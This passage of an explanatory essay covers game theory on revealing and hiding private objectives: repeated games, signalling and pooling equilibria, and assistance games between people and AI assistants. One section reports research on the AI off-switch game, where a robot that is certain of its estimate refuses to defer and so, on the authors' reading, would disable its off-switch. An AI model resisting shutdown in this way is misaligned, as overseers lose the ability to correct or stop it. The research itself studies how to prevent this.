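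An informed player in state A is willing to play Bottom because a careful opponent makes Top and Bottom pay the same on average. After seeing Top, the opponent can play Middle half the time and Right half the time, which pays the informed player an average of 1 in state A (half of 0 plus half of 2) and 1 in state B (half of 4 minus half of 2). After seeing Bottom, the opponent can get the same result by playing Left half the time and Right half the time.

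| Game at even odds | Reveal nothing | Reveal everything | Best long-run average | A single round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poacher and warden | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Driver and inspector | −1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three columns | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Aumann and Maschler proved that these long-run figures all follow one rule. The value of the long game is cav u(p), where cav u is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. Its graph is the shape of a string stretched tightly over the top of the graph of u. The informed player should reveal nothing where the string touches the graph, and should split the belief between the nearest touching points where the string hangs above it. The poacher's u is a hump, so the string follows it everywhere. The driver's u is a dip, so the string runs straight from certainty of one state to certainty of the other. In the three-column game, the string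 runs level between the two peaks.

Splitting shows that the informed player can get this much. Proving that they can't get more is harder. Renault's proof depends on an exact link between using information and revealing it. The average distance the opponent's belief moves in a round equals the average distance between how the informed player acts in the true state and how they act averaged over the states. If the informed player ignores the state, the belief doesn't move, and the more their actions depend on the state, the more it moves on average. If the opponent always plays the best reply to their current belief, the informed player's expected payoff in a round is at most u at that belief, plus an amount proportional to how far the belief then moves. But the belief can't keep moving by large amounts forever. Once it has nearly settled, the informed player earns at most about u at that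 belief, and the average of u over the beliefs where it might settle can't exceed cav u.

That argument assumes an opponent who knows the informed player's strategy, which real opponents seldom do and don't need to. Renault describes a strategy, built on a theorem of David Blackwell's, in which the uninformed player keeps a running score for each state and never forms a belief. The warden would keep two tallies, one of what the poacher would have averaged so far if the deer were in the north wood, and one of the same figure for the south wood. Each night the warden guards each wood with a probability proportional to how far its tally exceeds 1/4. If neither tally exceeds 1/4, the warden can guard either wood. In the long run, neither tally stays above 1/4, so the warden can hold the poacher to the value of the game without learning where the deer are.

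### The information budget

On average, each observation lowers the entropy of the opponent's belief or leaves it unchanged. Entropy can't fall below zero, so the expected drops over the whole game add up to at most the entropy of the prior, however the informed player spreads out their disclosures. With two equally likely states, this limit is 1 bit. The driver reveals the full bit on the first day, the poacher reveals nothing, and the player in the three-column game reveals 0.19 bits and then stops.

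Distance behaves differently from entropy, because small steps are cheap. Moving a belief from 0.5 to either 0.6 or 0.4 costs about 0.03 bits, while a step a tenth as long costs only about a hundredth as much. A belief that wanders back and forth in small steps can therefore cover a lot of ground on a small budget. How much ground is the subject of Neyman (2012), in *The Maximal Variation of Martingales of Probabilities and Repeated Games*. Add up the absolute changes in the probability of every state, over k rounds. The expected total is at most

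√(2kH)

where H is the entropy of the prior in natural logarithms, which is 0.69 times the figure in bits. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely objectives and 100 rounds. The bound is about 37. An older bound, √(k(d − 1)) for d states, gives 316, which is no help because no belief can move by more than 2 in a round, or 200 in all. For just two states, though, the older bound is slightly better.

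These limits on movement also limit how much an informed player can gain from the game being finite. If G is the largest payoff in absolute value, Neyman shows that the average over k rounds exceeds cav u by at most G√(2H/k). In the poaching game, Renault's version of the bound is 1/√k, so the poacher can average at most 0.35 over 100 nights, compared with 0.25 in the long run. Over 400 nights, the largest possible advantage is half as big. Neyman also shows that for some games no bound of a smaller order holds.

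The informed player's total extra gain over N rounds can grow no faster than √N, and sometimes it stops growing altogether. Sandomirskiy illustrates both cases with a trader who knows whether an asset is worth 0 or 1. In every round, the trader and an uninformed dealer each name a price, and whoever names the higher price buys one unit from the other. If prices can be any number, the trader can profit from a tiny change in price that reveals only a tiny amount of information, and the total gain grows like √N. If there is a smallest coin, the trader has to move the price by at least that much to profit. Each profitable trade then reveals a good deal, and the total gain stays below a fixed limit however many rounds there are. So restricting a rival to coarse actions can make it easier to learn what the rival knows.

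Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information*, tested whether people behave this way by having them play such zero-sum games in a laboratory. In most cases, information was worth about as much to the players as the theory predicted, and it was worth less when the game had more rounds. But when the best plan was to ignore what they knew, they couldn't do so completely. A watcher facing a human opponent may therefore learn a little even where the theory predicts it will learn nothing.

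All of this assumes that the state is fixed. If it changes during play, old information goes out of date and the informed player has something new to hide or reveal. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) studies games that switch between two states at known rates, with very short gaps between rounds. Without new information, the opponent's belief drifts towards the long-run share of time spent in each state. In the paper's version of the poaching game, where state A may turn into state B and stay there, the informed player still reveals nothing, and their payoff follows u as the belief drifts. With the signs reversed, the informed player reveals the state all the time.

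In between, the informed player alternates silence with disclosure. They stay silent while the belief drifts through values that suit them. When it reaches the edge of a range they want to avoid, they reveal just enough to hold it there, until at some random moment their action makes it jump to the other side of the range. Someone whose objective changes with the week or the season may therefore plan both a long silence and the sudden disclosure that follows it.

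### When interests are mixed

Most people who deal with a system that learns about them have interests that partly overlap and partly conflict with the system's, much as a buyer and a seller both want the sale but disagree about the price. When interests are mixed, no single number describes the value of the game, so the analysis must instead find which pairs of payoffs the two players can reach in equilibrium.

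Aumann, Maschler and Stearns began with what they called joint plans, in which the informed player first uses a few early actions to signal something about the state. These actions don't affect payoffs, because only the long-run average counts. The players then follow the pattern of play agreed for that signal, and if either departs from it, the other punishes them for the rest of the game. The plan must give each player at least what they could secure alone. It must also give the informed player no reason to send a misleading signal, so if they might send either of two signals in the same state, both must give them the same payoff. Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, contrasts this with models of persuasion, in which the informer commits to a rule for sending signals before learning the state. An informer who already knows the state and can't commit faces the stricter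 condition of having no reason to mislead, which also limits what cheap talk can convey.

Some equilibria need more than one signal. *Nonzero-Sum Two-Person Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Hart, 1985) characterises all the equilibria of these games. Each consists of a series of communications that leads to an outcome both players prefer to being punished. Some of these communications reveal part of the state, while others only coordinate the players through a lottery that neither can rig. In the lottery, each player picks one of two actions with equal probability, and they follow one plan if their choices match and another if they don't. As long as one player chooses at random, the other can't change the odds. A player may therefore reveal a little, use a lottery to select the next plan, and then reveal more. *Repeated games with incomplete information and discounting* (Pęski,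 2014) notes that some games have equilibrium payoffs that no finite number of disclosures can even approximate.

Hart's result covers games in which the uninformed player doesn't know their own payoffs. A much simpler answer is available if they do. Shalev (1994), in *Non-Zero-Sum 2-Person Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Known-Own Payoffs*, showed this for one informed player, and Cripps and Thomas (2000), in *Some Asymptotic Results in Discounted Repeated Games of One-Sided Incomplete Information*, state his conditions exactly. Assign to each objective θ a pattern of play, meaning how often each pair of actions occurs. The payoffs are equilibrium payoffs if and only if some such assignment produces them and meets these conditions:

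- under every objective, the uninformed player gets at least what they could secure in the ordinary game;
- the uninformed player has a single punishment, usable without knowing the objective, that would hold the informed player to no more than the patterns give, whichever objective is true;
- under every objective, the informed player likes their own pattern at least as much as the pattern for any other objective.

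These are the payoffs the players would get if the informed player truthfully announced the objective at the start. But the theorem is about payoffs, and an equilibrium with the same payoffs may reveal much less than the announcement would.

### A buyer and a pricing system

A seller's pricing system is in Shalev's position. It earns the price of each sale and can add up its earnings without knowing anything about the buyer's objective. The objective is useful only for predicting what the buyer will accept.

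Suppose a system sells an item that costs it nothing to supply, and a buyer can use one a week. The item is worth 10 to a keen buyer and 6 to a lukewarm one, and the system thinks the two equally likely. In an endless game without discounting, one of Shalev's equilibria has the keen buyer disclose their value at once and go on paying 6 every week. The system could ask for more, but the buyer would then stop buying. In other equilibria the keen buyer pays 9, but the system must then make it unattractive to pose as lukewarm, for example by selling to a lukewarm buyer at 6 in only one week out of four. A keen buyer who posed as lukewarm would gain 4 in a quarter of the weeks, an average of 1 a week, which is the same as they gain by paying 9 every week. The system would average 5.25 a week, less than the 6 it would earn by charging everyone 6, and lukewarm buyers would go without in most weeks.

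Forges and Salomon (2014), in *Bayesian Repeated Games and Reputation*, reach a similar result for any number of players who each know their own payoffs but not the others'. They also assume uniform punishments, meaning that the other players can punish someone as harshly as possible without knowing that person's objective. The pricing system can do this by charging 11, which leaves either kind of buyer with nothing. Shalev's second condition then requires only that each kind of buyer do at least as well as by never buying. Without discounting, every equilibrium in their setting gives the same payoffs as one with full revelation. But when several players have private payoffs, there may be no equilibrium, and Forges and Salomon show that this happens in a large class of games in which people decide whether to contribute to a public good.

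Real relationships end, and buyers can't always rely on a threat to walk away. Suppose the game lasts eleven weeks and the system tries a price of 8 in the first. A keen buyer who accepts gains 2 but reveals that the item is worth 10 to them, so the system charges 10 for the remaining ten weeks and they gain nothing more. A keen buyer who refuses gives up 2 but, if the price then drops to 6, gains 4 a week for ten weeks. So the keen buyer refuses, and so does the lukewarm buyer. Because both refuse, the system learns nothing and still considers the two types equally likely. Its best price is then 6, since a price of 10 would sell only half the time and earn 5 on average.

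Economists call this the ratchet effect because each sign that the buyer can pay more raises the price, and nothing lowers it again. The system can't easily solve this with a better offer. To make up for the 40 that a keen buyer would lose by accepting in the first week, it would have to give away the item and pay the buyer 30, and a lukewarm buyer would take that offer too.

A program that learns objectives from such data and takes the refusals literally will infer that the item is worth less than 8 to every buyer, when it is worth 10 to half of them. More weeks of the same data won't correct the error. The longer the relationship is expected to last, the more a keen buyer stands to lose by accepting early.

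### Impatience

Discounting undoes part of Shalev's result, and which part depends on who is more patient. Cripps and Thomas find that his conditions still hold approximately for the informed player's payoffs if that player is patient enough compared with the uninformed one. If a person keeps acting as they would under their true objective, the other player's forecast of their behaviour can be badly wrong in only a limited number of rounds. Those rounds have little effect on a very patient person's overall payoff. The other player eventually can predict what this person will do, but may still not know what they want.

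The result is different when both players are equally patient. Cripps and Thomas show that if the uninformed player is almost certain of the other's objective and both are patient enough, nearly every pair of payoffs that would be possible under certainty, and that gives each player more than they would get if punished, is close to an equilibrium. This fails without discounting, and Shalev gives an example in which an arbitrarily small doubt about a player's payoffs radically changes the set of equilibria. He also shows that a player can sometimes raise their minimum equilibrium payoff by creating such doubt, so being understood perfectly would put that player at a disadvantage.

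Pęski (2008), in *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side*, describes the full set of equilibrium payoffs for equally patient players when the informed player has two possible objectives and the uninformed player knows their own payoffs. The set is usually larger than it is without discounting. Every payoff in it can be approximated by equilibria in which the informed player discloses something in only a limited number of rounds. His 2014 paper extends this to more objectives and, under an extra condition, to several informed players. In one bargaining example, some of the efficient equilibria need a very large number of disclosures. Between disclosures, there may be long stretches in which the informed player would behave the same way under every objective. A watcher who has learned nothing for a hundred rounds therefore can't conclude that the person has nothing more to show.

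Even opponents can have something to trade if they discount future payoffs at different rates. *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side: The case of different discount factors* (Lehrer and Yariv, 1999) studies players whose interests are opposed in every round. One player may value early payoffs more than the other, so the repeated game as a whole need not be zero-sum, and some of the paper's examples have cooperative equilibria.

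### An assistant that shares the person's objective

Results that assume known own payoffs don't apply to the assistance game. The robot receives the same payoff as the human, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), so it doesn't know what its actions are worth to it until it knows θ. This puts the game in Hart's general case, where Forges and Salomon point out that the match with full revelation can fail, even with two players when only one has private information. Anyone applying a theorem from this literature to an assistant should therefore first check whether the uninformed player knows its own payoff.

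A more direct argument shows that the person gains from being understood when the payoff is fully shared. Suppose the payoff table is the same as the poacher's, but both players receive the payoff. If the person reveals nothing, the best the pair can do is agree on one cell and play it every time. Top and Left earns p, and Bottom and Right earns 1 − p, so at even odds they average 1/2. If the person reveals the state in the first round, they earn 1 in every round after that. The person therefore does better by revealing the state, whereas the poacher did better by staying silent.

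This holds in general because, for any fixed pair of actions, the expected shared payoff is a straight line in p. The best payoff the partners can get without revealing anything is the highest of these lines at each p, so its graph never bulges upwards. A straight line joining the graph's two ends, where the assistant is certain, therefore never falls below the graph. That line gives the expected payoff from full revelation, provided that revealing does not itself lower the payoff and the assistant responds well to what it learns. Under those conditions, full revelation is always among the best plans, though partners can still settle into an equilibrium in which the assistant learns nothing.

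An assistant can also fall between these cases. Suppose the traveller's booking assistant earns a commission on every ticket. It knows the part of its payoff that comes from commission, but not the part that depends on the traveller's satisfaction. Whether the traveller should make a preference for trains obvious depends on how the assistant would use that knowledge. If it would stop offering coaches, the traveller gains. If it would stop looking for cheap train tickets, the traveller has a reason to take the coach sometimes to hide the preference, and the assistant has a reason to doubt that the traveller's choices show what they really prefer.

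## Find the objectives that end up behind the same action

A person can act the same way under two different objectives even when they would gain from being understood. There may be fewer actions than objectives. The action that would distinguish the objectives may have drawbacks that outweigh the value of the information. Or the person and the assistant may have fallen into a habit that both would gain by changing together but neither can gain by changing alone. These cases look alike to the assistant, which sees only an action that fits several objectives, but it's worth finding out which one applies because the remedies differ.

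### Too few actions

If a person has one of three equally likely objectives but only two possible actions, an assistant that names the objective from the action can be right at most 2/3 of the time. It gives one answer for each action, so it leaves out at least one objective and is wrong whenever that objective is the true one. Randomising its answers doesn't help, because a random rule is an average of fixed rules, and none of those does better than 2/3.

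With m actions and n equally likely objectives, an assistant can identify the objective from the action at most m/n of the time. If some objectives are more likely than others, the limit is the sum of the m largest prior probabilities. For priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the limit with two actions is 0.9, so having fewer actions than objectives may hardly matter if the objectives beyond the m most likely are rare.

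The test compares the number of actions the assistant can tell apart with the number of different responses it might make. There can be fewer responses than objectives. If two of the three objectives call for the same response, two distinguishable actions are enough. If there are fewer distinguishable actions than responses, the person needs more actions or more rounds.

### A revealing action that costs too much

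In the two-method game, with its two equally likely objectives, method a is worth 4, method a′ is worth 3 and the right follow-up adds ζ. If the person always uses a, the assistant learns nothing and picks the right follow-up half the time, so each player averages 4 + ζ/2. If the person uses a for the first objective and a′ for the second, the methods average 3.5 and the follow-up is always right, which comes to 3.5 + ζ. Separating is better when

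3.5 + ζ > 4 + ζ/2

that is, when ζ is greater than 1. Below that, the person should pool. The assistant will often guess wrong, but the two players could not have done better by communicating through the choice of method.

The threshold stays at 1 even when one objective is much more likely than the other, provided that the rarer one is paired with a′. The person then gives up 1 only when the rarer objective comes up, which is exactly when the assistant would otherwise have guessed wrong and lost ζ.

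The result is worse if the person uses the slower method, a′, for the more common objective. If that objective has a probability of 0.9, separating in this way beats pooling only when ζ is above 9. Yet it is still an equilibrium for any ζ above 1, because a person who switched methods while the assistant kept its interpretation would be misunderstood. At ζ = 5, for example, the players average 8.1 this way, even though the assistant always learns the objective. They would average 8.5 if the person revealed nothing and 8.9 if the person used the slower method for the rarer objective.

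Differences in what actions are worth can also produce pooling, even when there are enough actions to separate the objectives. Sokota and colleagues include a third action, a″, worth 0. With three equally likely objectives, each needing its own follow-up, the person could give each objective its own action, but whether they should depends on ζ.

| Plan | Average from the methods | Chance of the right follow-up | Total | Best when |
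|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three use a | 4 | 1/3 | 4 + ζ/3 | ζ is below 1 |
| Two use a, one uses a′ | 11/3 | 2/3 | 11/3 + 2ζ/3 | ζ is between 1 and 4 |
| One each | 7/3 | 1 | 7/3 + ζ | ζ is above 4 |

In the middle range, the best plan is partial pooling. The person reveals as much as they can without giving up much, and the assistant has to guess the rest.

A designer can test for this cause by finding the plan with the highest reward and checking whether it has people with different objectives take the same action. If it does, a designer who wants the assistant to learn more has to reduce the reward a person gives up by taking the revealing action, or give the assistant another way to learn the person's objective.

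### A habit that neither player can break alone

Now let ζ be 10. Separating would earn 13.5 and pooling earns 9, so the players ought to separate. But suppose the assistant ignores which method the person used. Method a′ then lowers the person's payoff by 1 and brings no benefit, so the person uses a under both objectives. Because the person always uses a, the assistant can't learn anything from the method and loses nothing by ignoring it, so neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

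Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Sokota and colleagues describe how two learning programs could fall into it: the sender first learns that a gives the highest reward, the receiver finds nothing in the sender's choices to respond to, and the sender then gains nothing by signaling. Raising the stakes doesn't get them out. The loss compared with separating, ζ/2 − 1/2, grows without limit as ζ grows, but changing method still loses the person 1 and gains nothing.

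We can test whether habit is the cause by asking how the assistant would respond if the person took the unusual action. If it would respond exactly as before, different objectives can keep leading to the same action, however bad the result.

### What to make of an unexpected action

The assistant in that example never sees a′, so Bayes' rule leaves its belief after a′ open, and some of the possible beliefs keep the pool going. Game theorists have therefore looked for rules about which beliefs are reasonable. Cho and Kreps proposed one of the most widely used, the intuitive criterion, in 1987. Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, sets it out as a test with two steps, here put in terms of objectives:

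1. Take an action that nobody uses in the equilibrium. Find the objectives under which the person could do at least as well by using it, if the assistant gave the response they like best. The response must be a sensible one, meaning that it is best for some belief the assistant might hold.
2. Let the assistant believe that only those objectives could be behind the action. If the person would then gain under one of them even from the worst sensible response, the equilibrium fails.

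In Cho and Kreps's example, a man has beer or quiche for breakfast, and a stranger who sees his choice decides whether to challenge him to a duel. The stranger wants to fight only weak men. Strong men prefer beer and weak men prefer quiche, but both care more about avoiding the duel. In one equilibrium, everybody eats quiche because they fear that drinking beer would lead to a challenge, and the stranger leaves them alone because most men are strong. A weak man in this equilibrium already gets his favourite breakfast and no duel, so only a strong man could gain by switching to beer. The stranger should therefore conclude that a beer drinker is strong and leave him alone, in which case strong men will order beer.

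In the two-method game, the criterion's answer depends on how the assistant guesses in the pool. At even odds, the assistant may always choose the follow-up for the first objective, or it may toss a coin.

| The person's payoff | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|
| Pool on a, assistant always guesses the first | 4 + ζ | 4 |
| Pool on a, assistant guesses at random | 4 + ζ/2 | 4 + ζ/2 |
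| Switch to a′, best response | 3 + ζ | 3 + ζ |
| Switch to a′, worst response | 3 | 3 |

Suppose first that the assistant always guesses the first objective. A person with that objective gets 4 + ζ in the pool and could get no more than 3 + ζ from a′. A person with the second objective gets 4 in the pool and could get 3 + ζ from a′. If ζ is above 1, a′ could therefore benefit only the second person, so step 1 leaves only the second objective. In step 2 the assistant believes this, and its only sensible response is the follow-up for the second objective. That response gives the person 3 + ζ, which is more than 4, so the pool fails.

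In *Lecture 3* of an MIT game theory course, Wolitzky (2024) describes the idea behind the criterion as an implicit speech that goes with the action. Here the speech would be roughly, "You can tell that I have the second objective, because if I had the first, using the slow method could only have made me worse off."

The person can't make that speech if the assistant guesses at random. With either objective, the person gets 4 + ζ/2 in the pool and could get 3 + ζ from a′. When ζ is below 2, a person with either objective could not gain by deviating, so there is no deviation to interpret. When ζ is above 2, a person with either objective could gain, so step 1 rules out neither objective. The worst response in step 2 is then the wrong follow-up, which leaves the person with 3, less than the pool gives. The pool therefore survives at every ζ. *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games*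 (2017) points out that when two types of sender could both gain from an action, the criterion does not restrict which of them is likelier to have sent it. The paper's stricter rule does when one type has more to gain from the action than the other, but in the two-method game both types have the same amount to gain.

Random guessing is a best response only when the odds are exactly even. If the prior leans even slightly toward one objective, the assistant has a single best guess, and the criterion removes the pool for every ζ above 1. But this result depends on there being only two objectives. Suppose there is a third, with its own follow-up, and the assistant always guesses the first. Step 1 now leaves both the second and the third. If a person with the second objective switches to a′, the assistant may conclude that they have the third, and they would end up with 3 instead of 4. So this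 pool passes the test however large ζ is.

D1, a stricter test that Wolitzky also sets out, does better here. It discards a type if some other type would strictly gain under every response that made the action worthwhile for the first. It then requires a single response that deters every type at once. Once ζ exceeds 2, no response to a′ deters both the second and the third objective, because even guessing between them with equal probability gives each 3 + ζ/2. D1 still can't remove the pool with two objectives and random guessing, because the same random guess after a′ deters them both.

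These tests concern what a careful reasoner would infer. An actual assistant may not make the same inferences, and Cho and Kreps conceded that their own test was "not completely intuitive". In the pools that survive the tests, the person lacks a code, a shared understanding with the assistant of which objective a′ stands for. Players usually develop one through repeated play.

### When everyone wants the same response

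The two methods are equally good under either objective, but a person's choice between them can still show which objective they have. Each person wants the follow-up that matches their own objective, so they have no reason to pretend to have the other one. This no longer holds when everyone wants the same response.

Suppose an assistant serves a whole office and deals with urgent requests first. If everyone wants to go first and marking a request as urgent has no downside, everyone will mark theirs, and the mark will carry no information. Now suppose that anyone who marks a request as urgent has to stay by the phone all evening. Going first is worth 3. Staying is a burden of 1 for people with urgent work, who would have stayed late anyway, and 5 for everyone else. Then only people with urgent work will mark their requests.

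The critical assumption in Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) is that education costs productive people less. Employers can't see how productive an applicant will be, and every applicant wants the higher wage. Spence argued that if education cost everyone the same, everyone facing the same wage offers would choose the same amount of it, so employers couldn't use it to tell applicants apart.

In his example, half the workers may have a productivity of 1 and the others 2, and the employer pays what it expects a worker to produce. An amount y of education costs the first group y and the second group y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers skip education if 1 > 2 − y*, and the more productive ones get educated if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Any y* between 1 and 2 meets both conditions and gives an equilibrium in which the employer can tell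 the two groups apart. Education doesn't make anyone more productive. Everyone would earn 1.5 without it, but in these equilibria the less productive earn 1 and the more productive keep less than 1.5 after paying for their education, so everyone is worse off.

The intuitive criterion still favours separation here. Suppose nobody gets educated and everyone earns 1.5. Even if acquiring 0.6 units of education raised a worker's wage to 2, a less productive worker would be left with 1.4 after the cost of education, while a more productive one would keep 1.7, so only the more productive worker could gain. Wolitzky notes that the criterion selects the cheapest separating equilibrium when there are two types, but that the argument fails with three or more.

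Joseph Stiglitz objected to this reasoning, and his objection is clearest when less productive workers are rare. If they are one in a hundred and nobody signals, everyone earns 1.99. The criterion still selects separation, in which the less productive get 1 and the more productive keep at most 1.5. As Zeng explains, the criterion changes what the employer believes about workers who unexpectedly get an education, but not what it believes about those who make the usual choice. But if the more productive workers did start getting educated, the employer would think less of those who didn't and would no longer offer them 1.99.

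Zeng's alternative is to compare whole equilibria. One equilibrium is more persuasive than another if it contains a message whose senders would each prefer that equilibrium, either outright or once the others had switched to it. When few workers are unproductive, this test favours pooling. In the two-method game, it favours separating over pooling with random guesses when ζ exceeds 1, because a person with the first objective would rather have method a stand for that objective alone. But the test can't rank the two possible codes. Under each code, the person whose objective gets the faster method prefers that code, so each code is more persuasive than the other. Zeng acknowledges that such cycles can arise.

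### Help that makes imitation cheap

Anything that changes how much harder an action is for some people than for others can change whether the action separates them. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models job applicants who can buy AI help with an application letter. The employer sees the letter but not how the applicant produced it. Abler applicants write good letters with less effort, which is the difference Spence required. AI help saves weaker applicants more effort, so they start using it at a lower level of letter quality than abler applicants do. Over some range of quality, a weaker applicant using AI can then improve a letter more easily than an abler applicant writing by hand.

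An example that meets the model's conditions shows how this leads to pooling. Producing each unit of quality by hand takes effort worth 2 for a weaker applicant and 1 for an abler one. A subscription costs 3.6 and reduces the effort for each of the first ten units to editing, which is worth 0.2 for the weaker applicant and 0.1 for the abler one. Being taken for an able applicant is worth 10, and being taken for a weak one is worth nothing. Seven in ten applicants are able.

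Without AI, a stronger applicant can stand out with a letter of quality 5, which would cost a weaker one the full 10. With AI, in one equilibrium, everyone submits a letter of quality 2. The weaker applicants, for whom the subscription has just become worthwhile, have a total cost of 4, while the stronger ones write by hand at a cost of 2. The employer can't tell them apart and gives everyone an assessment worth 7.

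An abler applicant would gain 3 by standing out. In Vaccari's model, the employer applies D1, so it takes a better letter as a sign of ability only if the letter widens the cost gap between the two kinds of applicant, which is now 2. Slightly better letters narrow the gap, because weaker applicants can now improve theirs at so little cost. The gap returns to 2 only at quality 11. A letter that good would cost the abler applicant 5.6, which is 3.6 more than now and exceeds the gain of 3, so nobody writes one. A separating equilibrium also exists here, but it leaves both kinds of applicant worse off, and Vaccari's selection rule selects the pooling equilibrium, in which both send the same letter.

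Pooling can also be partial, with some weaker applicants sending the same letter as the abler ones and the rest sending a basic letter. Evidence that AI can't easily produce, such as a supervised work trial, restores separation if the employer has enough capacity for it. A smaller increase in capacity may end full pooling but leave partial pooling in place. When several providers compete to sell the same finished technology, the model also has a pricing equilibrium in which letters fully reveal ability.

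The model is about applicants' ability rather than their values. It relies on every applicant wanting the same high assessment, so it has little bearing on an assistant that would serve each objective differently. It fits the office assistant better, if people have to justify their urgent requests in writing and can have a program write the justification.

### Leaving the decision to the person

An assistant that can't tell the objectives apart may be able to hand the decision back to the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this in the off-switch game. A robot can carry out a plan at once, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then either lets the robot go ahead or switches it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds the stage at which the robot learns what the person wants. The person sends a message made up of choices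 between pairs of options, and the robot uses these choices to estimate how the person values the plan compared with leaving things as they are.

The person may be boundedly rational, meaning here that random noise sometimes makes them pick the worse option, more often when the two are close in value. Suppose the robot's plan is equally likely to be worth 4 or −2 to the person. Acting at once earns 1 on average and doing nothing earns 0. Deferring to someone who never errs earns 2 on average, because they stop the plan when it is bad. If they choose wrongly with probability e, deferring earns 2 − 3e, which beats acting only when e is below 1/3. If the robot is instead certain that the plan is worth 4, deferring can only do worse than acting, since the person might switch it off by mistake.

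Benavoli and colleagues prove the general version.

| | Person never errs | Person sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| Robot is certain | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is never best |
| Robot is uncertain | Deferring is always best | Depends on the uncertainty and the errors |

They interpret a robot that would not defer as one that would disable its off-switch, and conclude that a robot dealing with fallible people will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty is not sufficient, as the last cell of the table shows. If each message is also penalised, a robot that is certain won't defer even to a person who never errs, so they advise people who value the off-switch not to penalise messages.

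In the game as they define it, a robot that is certain is also right, so its refusal to defer does the person no harm. The danger comes from a robot that is certain and wrong. Their proof covers that case too, because it requires only that the robot have a single estimate with no spread around it. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices, a robot that used only its single best estimate never deferred. Three methods that tracked uncertainty all deferred some of the time, and differed little from one another.

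The paper also proves that the person has no incentive to deceive the robot, but people with different objectives could still pool on the same action out of habit. The robot in the model always interprets the person's choices as intended, and for most of the analysis each type of person can send only one message. The model therefore assumes that the assistant pays attention to a′, which is the hard part of the two-method game.

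Later that year, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, considered options that a person can't rank. A traveller may be unable to say whether a cheap, slow coach is better than an expensive, fast train. If a form offers only the coach and the train, the traveller has to pick one, so choosing the coach could mean either "I prefer the coach" or "I can't compare them". There are again too few actions, because the form has two answers for three states of mind.

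In their model, the traveller has two separate measures of value, say money and time. When forced to choose, the traveller combines them with a weight that varies a little each time, and so sometimes chooses the coach and sometimes the train. This looks like error to the robot, and the apparent error is largest where the two measures conflict. A perfectly rational person therefore looks boundedly rational, and a robot that is certain of its estimate will never defer to them. Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers usually collect the preference data for training language models this way, by making people choose between two answers.

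Their remedy is to let people answer that the options are incomparable. If the person is rational, deferring is then never worse than the alternatives. But when the measures conflict, the alternatives aren't worse than deferring either, and the theory gives the robot no basis for choosing between them. The authors expect that the extra uncertainty of estimating two measures will make robots defer more often, but they don't prove it.

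Benavoli and colleagues give an instruction to shut down strict priority, so that obeying it doesn't depend on the robot's estimates. The robot compares options first by whether they comply, and only then by how well they do the task. If obeying were worth a fixed number of points instead, a long enough list of tasks could outweigh it. They recommend building the priority in, because a robot that had to learn it from choices might see too few examples, or examples that didn't record whether the person had asked it to stop.

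## Work out what it costs to reveal an objective by acting

A person who chooses an action for what it shows instead of what it achieves gives up some payoff. In one round of the two-method game, with two equally likely objectives, the average loss is 0.5 and the gain from better follow-ups is ζ/2, so revealing the objective is worthwhile if ζ is above 1. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* has the same rule for a game in which one of the two signals reduces the payoff. If a correct response is worth 1, signalling stops being worthwhile once the average loss from it passes 0.5.

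Most people deal with an assistant more than once, so a single disclosure may go on helping for a long time.

### One disclosure, many rounds

Suppose the players repeat the two-method game for T rounds with θ fixed, and the assistant doesn't find out until the end which of its follow-ups were right. The person uses a or a′ in the first round according to their objective, and method a from then on. Compared with using a throughout, this loses 0.5 once and gains ζ/2 in each of the T rounds. It pays when

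Tζ/2 > 0.5

or in other words when ζ is above 1/T. Over ten rounds, a follow-up worth only 0.1 is enough to justify the slower method.

If the game has no fixed end but each round counts for δ times as much as the one before, the sum 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ) replaces T, and the threshold becomes 1 − δ. The factor δ can stand for impatience or for the chance of another round. A person who always thinks there is a 95 per cent chance of another round should reveal their objective if ζ is above 0.05.

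A person who waits until round k to reveal the objective still gives up 0.5, but has only T − k + 1 rounds left in which to benefit, and by the last round the threshold is back at 1. So a person who is going to reveal a fixed objective this way should do it at once, unless the assistant can learn it at a smaller loss by asking.

With more objectives, the person also has to trade off how quickly they reveal their objective against how much they lose by revealing it. For example, there might be eight equally likely objectives, each with its own follow-up. In a short code, each objective has its own sequence of three methods, such as a, a′, a. In a sparse code, the person uses a′ at most once: in round 1 for the first objective, round 2 for the second, and so on up to round 7 for the seventh, and never for the eighth.

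| | Short code | Sparse code |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds until the assistant is certain | 3 | Up to 7 |
| Average price | 1.5 | 0.875 |
| Follow-ups the assistant gets wrong meanwhile, on average | 1.25 | 2.625 |

The sparse code saves 0.625 on methods but loses 1.375 more follow-ups, so it is better only if ζ is below about 0.45 and the game lasts long enough.

If chance instead draws a new θ every round, whatever the person reveals is out of date by the next round, and the threshold stays at 1 however long the game lasts. In a middle case, the objective carries over to the next round with probability λ (at least 1/2) and otherwise switches to the other one. The players can then use a to mean "the same as last time" and a′ to mean "it has changed". The person loses 1 only when the objective changes, an average of 1 − λ a round, and the assistant is always right. In the long run this is better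 than revealing nothing if ζ/2 is greater than 1 − λ.

| How the objective behaves | Revealing pays if ζ is above |
|---|---|
| Fixed for T rounds | 1/T |
| Fixed, with discount factor δ | 1 − δ |
| Carries over with probability λ | 2(1 − λ) |
| New every round | 1 |

### When the person knows what is coming

The last row of the table assumes that the person learns each objective only when its round begins, but people often know earlier. Someone who has planned their month knows on Monday what they will want on Thursday, and can use Monday's action to reveal something about it. How much can they reveal without spoiling Monday's work?

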